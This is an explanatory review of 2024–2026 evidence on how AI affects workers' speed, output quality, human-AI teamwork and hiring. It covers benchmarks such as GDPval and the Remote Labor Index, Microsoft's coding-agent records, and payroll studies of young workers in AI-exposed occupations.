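In May 2026 METR published a survey, conducted between February and April, of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. METR asked them how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and how much more their work was worth to their team with it. The median answer for speed was three times faster. For value, it was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on how METR worded the question.

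AI can speed up work by much more than it raises the value of what workers produce, because it changes which tasks they choose. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 35 of them as she always did, and in the other five she uses AI to build dashboards and tidy old files, which would have taken 85 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast. But she would never have spent 85 hours on those extra tasks. If they are worth as much to her team as 20 hours of her usual work, she has produced 55 hours' worth of value in 40, or about 1.4 times as much.

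These estimates are self-reported, and there are reasons to doubt them. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more of the measures. METR could check publicly available results for two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, probably because they knew about the first trial, though knowing about it could also have made them too cautious. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI while believing that it saved them time. The two groups did different work, so both findings could be right, but the recalled figure deserves little weight.

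The difference between speed and value also affects estimates that do not depend on workers' opinions. Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write each change without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, compared with 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure represents two of only 101 working days. For the typical change, the highest of the three estimates was two and a half times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something else.

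### What the agents of 2026 added at Microsoft

METR noted in its survey report that most of the relevant experiments, apart from its own two trials, date from 2024 or earlier. Evidence about the agents of 2026 comes largely from company records of workers who chose whether to use AI.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses Microsoft's records of tens of thousands of its engineers from January to April 2026, when the company was introducing two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It counts merged pull requests, which are changes that become part of a program's shared code. The first adopters merged an estimated 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The estimate is based on more than a year of earlier records and the output of engineers who never used the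 agents.

The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be chance. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found that an initial gain disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the newer tools are better, or because less enthusiastic users joined later in the earlier study and lowered its average.

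Engineers who chose to adopt the agents may have differed from the others in ways the estimate does not account for. The researchers checked for this by testing for an effect as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, and found none. That makes it unlikely that the adopters were already pulling ahead, though they could still have begun busier projects in January. In a second analysis, the researchers compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more. People probably use the agent more and merge more in busy weeks, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues do not interpret this pattern as causal.

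Pull requests are an imperfect measure of output because, as Becker and colleagues had pointed out, an engineer can split the same work into more of them. Some engineers said they now did jobs they would once have skipped, such as breaking up an unwieldy test file. That work may be worth having, but when engineers shift towards tasks that AI speeds up, the speedup is larger than the gain in value. A count of pull requests also gives a tidied test file the same weight as a feature that customers pay for. Microsoft sells AI tools and owns GitHub, as the researchers acknowledge.

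The result is again evidence of improvement, here in the amount of work each engineer finishes. It doesn't show whether Microsoft will want more or fewer engineers when each one merges more code. Microsoft's engineers had had access to older versions of Copilot for several years, so the 24% is an estimate of what agents added for people who already had AI, not of the difference between working with AI and working without it.

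## Which tasks can AI do alone, and does a person still add anything?

Microsoft's records show that engineers finished more work with agents, but not what the agents would have produced alone. To test for complementary performance, a researcher needs scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

gain = pair's score − the better of the two separate scores

Suppose a tax adviser answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, an AI answers 85, and the adviser working with the AI answers 80. An experiment that only compared advisers with and without AI would show a 5-point improvement, but the adviser with AI still scores 5 points below the AI alone. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, people who used AI to look for fake hotel reviews scored 4 points lower, and people who used it to sort pictures of birds scored 9 points higher.

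The adviser could have scored 80 by tossing a coin whenever she and the AI disagreed. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, both are right on about 64 questions and both are wrong on about 4. Only the AI is right on another 21, and only she is right on the remaining 11. If she sides with the AI on all 32 of these, the pair scores 85, so to beat the AI she has to pick the right answer in more than 65% of them. If she always picked it, the pair would score 96.

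### What AI can do without help

How much a person can add depends on how good the AI is alone. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, measured this with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and a typical one takes about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled work from the AI and a professional. They spent more than an hour on each comparison and could call a tie.

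In 2025 the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, with GPT-5.2 Pro winning 60% and tying 14% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Newer models may well do better, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post lists no GDPval score. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs newer models on the same tasks, but ranks them against each other rather than against professionals.

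A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losing work is. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated 29% of it unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its work was unfit for use. A person who could identify that 18% would have added a great deal.

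AI does much worse on the Remote Labor Index. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them already completed by freelancers, including animations, product designs, architectural drawings and data analysis. The projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5. AI agents received the same brief and files. Three evaluators then compared each result with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

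At the release in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Some failures were crude. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes, and in other projects the look of a house changed from one 3D view to the next. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%. The latest leaderboard from Scale Labs, which runs the human grading, has Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project.

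Part of this rise comes from giving agents more time and software. The first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a later set-up that gives them up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with much more time and software than the first agents, so most of the later rise is probably due to better models.

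### Why the two tests give such different impressions

In February 2026 the best AI matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval's tasks but on only 4% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Differences in the kind of work probably explain most of the gap. The Remote Labor Index only includes projects whose results evaluators could inspect in a web viewer, so it leans towards video, design and 3D models. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing to produce a document or spreadsheet, and AI is much better with text than with images or sound.

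The projects are also larger, but size seems to matter less than one would expect. The Center for AI Safety found that its agents succeeded no less often on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. The agents could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

The standards differ too. A GDPval expert can prefer a well-organised report that contains a small mistake, whereas a client who receives a video without its ending will reject the whole project. Brand and Burnham add that the agents in the freelance tests had to work on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop or some other standard design programs.

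Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that require talking to coworkers, and Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring and project management. Both studies also gave the AI everything it needed at the start. For these reasons, neither percentage is an estimate of how much knowledge work AI can do. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored near-perfectly, people would delegate tasks to it and check the results, and whole professions would not disappear.

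### Broad progress, with large gaps between tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT FutureTech study, tested a wider range of ordinary office work. More than 40 models attempted examples of over 3,000 O*NET tasks that involve text, and people who had done such work provided more than 17,000 evaluations. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without editing.

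AI's success rate on tasks that take a person three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Success fell only gradually with task length, from 60% to about 52% when tasks were ten times as long, and newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. This is the "rising tide" of the title. The researchers had expected that AI might instead fail at longer tasks and then suddenly master them, as METR's tests of software tasks had suggested. Average success ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

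A score of 7 means only "minimally sufficient". From curves fitted to all their models together, Mertens and colleagues estimate that a model has roughly a 59% chance of reaching that score on a four-hour task, about a 48% chance of producing work of average quality, and about a 25% chance of producing superior work. The evaluators judged answers that no client had acted on. At Boston Consulting Group, graders gave high marks to persuasive recommendations that were wrong, so some of the accepted answers may have contained mistakes that would show up only in use. The researchers had also dropped tasks on which a model seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of the time, so the success rates don't apply to office work as a whole.

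Success can vary much more within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. An AI researcher may, in the same week, monitor training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and write inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. The agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026).

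These rates cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If they kept back work they expected an agent to get wrong, 46% is too high for their work as a whole. If they also gave agents harder work as the agents improved, the rise from 23% understates the progress. OpenAI sells these agents, but it had little reason to publish a 75% failure rate on inference code unless it was true.

### What happens when a person joins in

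None of these tests had people and AI working together. The broadest evidence on pairs is still the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which pairs usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs fell short on tasks that involved making a decision, such as classifying an image, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, though only about a tenth of the 370 comparisons were of that kind. A person choosing between two diagnoses can only accept the AI's or overrule it, whereas a writer can keep the good parts of a draft and rewrite the rest. Pairs did not do noticeably better when the AI explained its answer or stated its confidence.

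An experiment with radiologists helps explain the losses on decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was about as accurate as the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent opinions although both came from the same image. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* only assumes this double counting, but Agarwal and colleagues observed it in professionals.

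One radiology study concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid the mistakes they make when using AI, a hospital would usually do best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rarely both. The AI in the study was an image classifier that gave probabilities, not a language model that could discuss a case.

Doctors who use language models can run into the same problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested how well 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so it also did much better than the doctors who used it. However, the researchers wrote GPT-4's prompt carefully, while the doctors had to write their own,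 so part of the gap reflects skill at using the tool.

Members of the public did worse still. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. A doctor would have known which symptoms to mention, but knowledge workers who use AI outside their own field are in much the same position as these participants.

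Patwardhan and colleagues did not observe pairs, but they calculated how much time a professional could save by asking an AI to do a task, reviewing the result, and doing the task herself if it wasn't good enough. On average the task takes her 404 minutes and the review 109:

expected time = AI's time + 109 + (1 − win rate) × 404

With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, this comes to about 360 minutes, so she works 1.12 times as fast as she would alone, although GPT-5 on its own is 90 times as fast as she is. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, she would be slower than she is without AI. If the win rate were 74% and the review took the same time, she would need about 219 minutes, and the review would take half of that.

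The calculation assumes that she always recognises an answer that is worse than her own. If she did, she could keep the better answer each time, and the pair would never do worse than either alone. The experiments suggest that people often can't do this.

### Why pairs fall short

The most common reason is probably the one in the tax adviser's case, that when she and the AI disagree, she can't tell which of them is right. Their disagreements include the 11 questions that only she gets right and the 21 that only the AI gets right. If she trusts the AI too much, she will get some of the 11 wrong, and if she trusts it too little, she will get some of the 21 wrong. Why people trust AI too much or too little is a question for the psychology of over-reliance, but she would face this difficulty even if she had no bias.

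She also has less to add when she and the AI make the same mistakes. If she misses every question that the AI misses, the pair can't score higher than the AI's 85, however wisely she chooses. This could easily happen when both rely on the same textbooks. Clinical history helped the radiologists because it contained information that the image did not.

Information can also fail to pass between a person and a model. In the British experiment, people often left out details the model needed and did not always follow its correct suggestions.

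A firm can avoid some of these losses by dividing the work instead of having the AI and a person do the same task. Suppose that 80 of the 100 tax questions are standard and 20 are unusual. The AI gets 95% of the standard questions and 45% of the unusual ones right, for a total of 76 + 9 = 85, as before. The adviser gets 75% of both kinds right. If the firm sends the standard questions to the AI and the unusual ones to her, the total is 76 + 15 = 91, a gain of 6, and nobody has to weigh two opinions. IDx-DR already divides eye screening with specialists in this way. The arrangement works only if the firm can recognise an unusual question before anyone answers it.

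### Is complementary performance a temporary stage?

People who think that a person's contribution disappears usually cite chess. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake.

The arithmetic supports the same conclusion. In the table, the adviser always gets 75 of 100 questions right, her mistakes are independent of the AI's, and only the AI improves. The last column covers the questions where she and the AI disagree and one of them is right, and gives the share she must settle correctly to do better than the AI alone.

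| AI alone | Best possible pair | Largest possible gain | Disagreements she must settle correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 93.75 | 18.75 | more than 50% |
| 85 | 96.25 | 11.25 | more than 65% |
| 95 | 98.75 | 3.75 | more than 86% |
| 99 | 99.75 | 0.75 | more than 97% |

As the AI improves, the person working with it has less to add and needs better judgement to add it. Consistent with this, the meta-analysis found that human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person.

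The argument holds for a fixed task on which the AI can keep improving, and both conditions can fail. An AI can't get every answer right if it lacks information that only the person has, such as a client's remark on the telephone. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. A person who supplies that context adds something, however able the model is. But people may not always have to supply it. One of Scale Labs' tests measures whether agents notice that information is missing and ask the right question. The best model now scores about 80%, while GPT-6 Astra scores 65%.

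AI might also take over checking. In the latest tests on the freelance projects, a second AI reviews the first one's work as a demanding client would, and the Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results. But when the center tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge tuned on older models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image-generator picture of a redesigned bathroom alongside a malformed 3D model, and a judge had to open the model to notice the problem. People who can operate design software were therefore still adding a lot in mid-2026, even if only by rejecting work.

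Work also changes as AI improves. In September 2026 OpenAI said its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks while people still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Complementary performance could therefore be brief on each task but last a long time in a job, provided that people keep finding tasks at which AI is not yet better. How long they can do so depends on how fast AI improves. If recent trends hold, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 80% to 95% of the time by 2029, and to need several more years for near-perfect results. They regard this as a fast scenario. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months, though on a narrower range of work.

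A firm may also keep a person on a task after she has stopped improving the result, because replacing her costs too much. Krass reports an MIT estimate that automating work with computer vision would be worthwhile for less than 4% of American labour compensation. Office work is cheaper to automate, because firms can rent a general language model. OpenAI calculates that GPT-5 did its GDPval tasks for less than a four-hundredth of a professional's cost. Most of the remaining expense was the professional's time spent reviewing the work and redoing what was not good enough.

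## Has the replacement of tasks shown up in hiring, jobs and pay?

An AI system that does a day's work for a few dollars affects employment only when employers respond to it, and they may sell more work, dismiss staff or not recruit the next person. Payroll records, surveys and company accounts help show which of these is happening, and so whether AI is a complement in the economist's sense, which concerns the demand for a person's labour. In the best-known forecast, recounted by Chicago Booth Review, Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. By the summer of 2026 nothing on that scale had appeared in American employment figures, but young people in some occupations had fallen behind.

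### Young workers in the payroll records

The most discussed evidence comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) estimated that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

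Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the study in August with records up to June 2026. They follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used ADP's services throughout the period. They sort occupations into five groups using the 2023 exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The table gives the change in employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

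| Group | Change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | up about 6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | up about 4% |
| All workers aged 35 to 40 | up about 11% |
| All workers aged 22 to 25 | down about 2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | down about 11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | up about 10% |

The headline figure is now 19%, calculated from the last two rows. If young people's employment in exposed occupations had grown by 10% like the rest, it would be 110 for every 100 in November 2022. It is 89, which is 19% lower. The same calculation gave 15% with data to July 2025, so the gap has widened. The rise from 16% to 19% doesn't measure this widening, because the 16% came from a different method that compared different groups.

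The 19% is also not the share of young workers who lost a job, because the gap widens whenever new entrants choose less exposed occupations. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten of the next year's entrants become home health aides instead of programmers. The exposed group is now 18% smaller than the other, at 90 against 110, and nobody is out of work. Some of this has probably happened. The monthly dashboard that Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) runs with ADP shows that employment has grown more among young home health aides, whose work is barely exposed to AI, than among older ones. But total employment at ages 22 to 25 has fallen slightly while every older group has grown, so movement between occupations can't be the only cause.

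### Interest rates, overhiring and education

Interest rates began to rise in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. Those companies employ many young programmers, so the drop in hiring could look like an effect of AI.

The November 2025 version dealt with this by comparing workers inside the same firm in the same month. If a software company hires fewer programmers and fewer warehouse staff alike, the cut affects both sides of the comparison and drops out. The 16% is the difference that remained after this control. The control works well for shocks that affect a whole firm, but it can't remove those that affect only particular jobs within it. For example, a company that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 would cut back on junior programmers but not on warehouse staff.

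Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. It kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. The relative position of exposed occupations had already returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later fall took them below that level. Interest rates and pandemic overhiring are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

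Education is a harder problem. Exposed occupations tend to require degrees, and the gap shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar levels of education. Something other than AI, such as a surplus of young graduates, may have reduced demand for them. Or AI may be reducing it because AI is good at what degrees teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't fully answer Rai's objection that exposure scores largely identify desk jobs, although the gap remains after controlling for remote work.

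The August version is more cautious than the previous one in two other ways. In 2025 the researchers wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before language models spread. They now report that some of the trends had begun to diverge earlier, particularly around the pandemic. They have also stopped leading with the within-firm estimate. About 30% of the records lack a job title. After the researchers filled many of these gaps and improved the matching of titles to occupations, the estimate still pointed in the same direction but depended more on how they set up the analysis. The 19% comes from a simple comparison that avoids those choices but controls for less, so its larger size does not make it stronger evidence than the 16%.

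ADP's clients are not representative of the American economy either. The sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to the Census Bureau's recent changes to its population weights. However, government administrative records show broadly the same raw pattern by age and industry. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have also found falls in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have estimated what AI caused.

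### Where people delegate and where they collaborate

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's chat records to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern, so the researchers regard it as one of the better reasons to suspect that AI contributed to the decline.

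It is also the most direct link so far between two meanings of "complement", because shared work, as measured in chat records, is correlated here with demand for workers, as measured in payroll records. The August version replaces Anthropic's word "augmentative" with "complementary", but the classifier still measures the same thing and cannot detect a colleague whose work the AI has replaced. The main results also rely on usage data that Anthropic released in March 2025, about two years after young people's employment in these occupations began to fall.

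The researchers suggest that age matters because younger and older workers rely on different kinds of knowledge. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which can be learned from textbooks and written procedures. It has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. This fits the idea that a language model replaces the knowledge graduates bring to a job but complements what experienced workers have learned on it. In the November 2025 version, however, among occupations with few college graduates, employment in those more and less exposed to AI diverged for workers up to the age of 40, so experience seems to protect some workers less than others.

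Turnover within age groups could explain part of the age pattern. Workers leave the 22-to-25 group within four years, so its size depends heavily on recent hiring. If a firm stops hiring, its number of 23-year-olds falls almost at once, while its number of 45-year-olds hardly changes. Any hiring freeze in exposed occupations would therefore reduce employment among young workers first, whether or not AI had made senior workers more valuable.

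### Studies that find little change

Other researchers have found much less in the same labour market. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate to examine June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because graduates' unemployment is highest then, and 2026 because it might be the first year in which enough employers used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. They also found no such rise when they counted people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one, which raised the rate by nearly two percentage points. They did find some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations that people can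 do remotely.

This is compatible with the payroll finding. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a hospital administrator counts as employed in the survey, while the payroll records show one fewer programmer. Surveys also reach few recent graduates, so a modest rise in unemployment might be hard to distinguish from chance variation. The result does rule out a sudden collapse in graduates' prospects, which some business leaders had predicted for 2026.

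*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compares how far the mix of occupations across the whole workforce has moved since ChatGPT's release with the years after personal computers and the internet arrived. Its measure is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. If an economy goes from 50 clerks and 50 nurses to 47 clerks and 53 nurses, three workers in a hundred would have to switch back, so the index is 3%. The mix had changed a little faster than in the early internet years, by about one percentage point, but it was already changing before ChatGPT appeared. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so this index could easily miss what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. Their payroll records also show no widespread displacement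 across the whole workforce.

Denmark has better records than the United States for linking AI use to individual workers. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records of their hours and earnings. They compared users with non-users, and workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with those whose employers did not. They found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Users said they saved about 3% of their time, but little of that gain reached their pay.

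The Danish study is stronger than the American ones in that it observes who used AI instead of inferring it from an occupation's score. But it compares people in work, so it misses graduates whom nobody hired. It also covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before most of the growth in agents. If firms that adopt AI take customers from firms that don't, employment may change at both, and comparing them will misstate AI's effect on employment.

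Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, looked for the same effects inside American firms between 2010 and 2023, mostly before language models. They measured both an occupation's average exposure to AI and how unevenly that exposure was spread across its tasks. Demand for workers fell as average exposure rose. For a given average, demand was higher when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, as the theory of bottlenecks predicts. Firms that used AI also became more productive and hired more people overall, which largely offset the loss in exposed occupations. The total effect on employment was therefore small, even though demand fell for occupations that AI affected across the board.

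### Work sold one task at a time

On freelance websites, a job is often a single task, such as a translation or a logo. The client owes the freelancer nothing afterwards and can switch to AI the next day. If AI substitutes for people in particular tasks, the change should appear on these sites first.

The replacement of tasks showed up quickly in freelance work. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied the freelance website Upwork in the months after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers in writing-related occupations won about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than comparable freelancers in less affected occupations. Good past ratings did not protect them. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that, within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts on another large platform for work such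 as writing and coding fell by about 21% more than posts for work that depends on manual skills.

Clients in these studies bought fewer hours of human work for tasks a chatbot could do, which is evidence of substitution in the economic sense, though with very old models. It is weaker evidence about employees, because an employer who saves two hours on a report still has to pay the writer for the day and may give her other work, whereas a client who doesn't need a writer doesn't post a job. Some of the fall may also reflect clients who wrote their own text with ChatGPT, which would make them more productive but reduce freelancers' income.

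The payroll study would miss these losses, because it includes only full-time employees. So would most of the surveys, if the freelancer lives abroad.

### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little sign of the lower pay or slower pay growth one would expect if demand for a group of workers fell. Base pay has followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and employers have adjusted the number of people they employ instead. The pay measure leaves out bonuses and shares, which make up much of some programmers' income. Employers also rarely cut the salaries of existing staff, so pay may react later than hiring.

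Average pay can rise when a firm loses junior staff, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose a firm has four juniors on $50,000 and six seniors on $100,000, an average of $80,000. If two juniors leave and the firm replaces neither, the average rises to $87,500.

In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth* on a study suggesting that AI might be slowing pay growth, and lowering living standards, without necessarily taking jobs. This does not contradict the payroll result, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with others and would not detect a slowdown that affected both equally. That could happen if people who can no longer find work as programmers compete for other jobs and hold down pay there. But wage growth across a whole economy can slow for many reasons, and without an unaffected group for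 comparison, attributing the slowdown to AI is much harder than attributing a gap between occupations to it.

### Posts that never open

Much of the public argument is about layoffs, and employers now attribute many of them to AI. Live in the Future's *Labor & AI* reports that employers blamed AI for more job cuts in the first five months of 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, when the total was about 67,600. They blamed it for 38,579 in May alone. American employers dismiss more than a million and a half people in an ordinary month, so even that peak is a small part of the total. The figures also rely on employers' own explanations, and a company would rather tell its investors that it has automated work than that its sales are weak.

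In the payroll study, however, the gap for young workers arises mainly because firms hire fewer of them, not because more of them leave. A hypothetical firm might have 100 junior staff, a quarter of whom leave or are promoted each year, and normally recruit 25 to replace them. If it started using AI for part of their work and recruited only 15 a year, it would have 90 juniors after one year, about 83 after two and about 77 after three. It would have dismissed nobody, and the people it would otherwise have hired would have no grievance because they wouldn't know that the jobs would have existed.

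A growing firm can use AI in place of people without cutting staff. If it has 20 people checking documents, plans to have 30 next year and then decides that 20 are enough, its headcount stays the same and the substitution shows up only in the abandoned plan.

Interviews can reveal companies' hiring plans. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews that its economists held at 58 American companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the position had been eliminated, according to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*. Most of the reductions were at companies that expected to grow without hiring the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from leaving a post empty after someone resigned. One company deployed an agent to check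 documents against its approval rules, then cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the company's databases themselves, though Neely points out that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing such queries.

The companies nevertheless said that most of their uses of AI brought returns by raising output, not by cutting costs. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, adds that a smaller number were hiring more because of AI, and that some of the most valuable uses involved reorganising work, for example by letting one employee run a process from start to finish or moving people to tasks that models could not do, such as judging a sale. AI may complement such a company's current staff in every sense while substituting for the applicants it no longer needs. At most of these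 firms, demand has apparently not grown as fast as output.

Faisal also reports that many of the companies cut back on contractors, especially those abroad. The finding of "few layoffs" covers jobs in the United States, so it leaves out a support worker in Manila whose contract ended. ADP's records of full-time employees would also leave out contractors.

Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so its proportions do not describe American business as a whole. All of them are Anthropic customers, and a manager who says "we hired less because of AI" is comparing actual hiring with a plan that nobody can check. She may credit AI with a saving that the company would have made anyway. Anthropic also stands to gain from both findings, since reduced hiring suggests that Claude saves money and few layoffs make it look harmless. Other evidence supports the finding on hiring, however. The finance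 chief of the software company ServiceNow told investors in October that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people", and the payroll records, which are independent of Anthropic's customers, also show companies adjusting through reduced hiring.

### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which uses AI about as heavily as any company, has also published a report on its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that juniors had made up a smaller share of technical recruits as the company's agents did more. Since early 2025, their share of technical recruits has fallen from 27% to 9%, and their share of all technical staff from 21% to 14% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Advertised junior posts have dropped sharply since December 2025. In an internal survey in April 2026,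 about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026).

These are shares, and the company was growing very fast. It tripled in size in a year, and its technical departments grew too. If they grew by half, the number of juniors would not have changed, because 21 in every 100 would have become 21 in every 150. If they grew by more, Anthropic now employs more junior technical staff than before. The figures therefore show that it prefers experienced people for new posts, but they don't show that juniors have lost their jobs. AI is also not the only possible reason for the preference. A company that has become rich and famous can attract experienced engineers who would not have joined two years earlier.

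Managers do cite AI when explaining whom they hire. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. In interview scores, hiring managers have likewise given more weight to autonomy and judgement and less to technical expertise.

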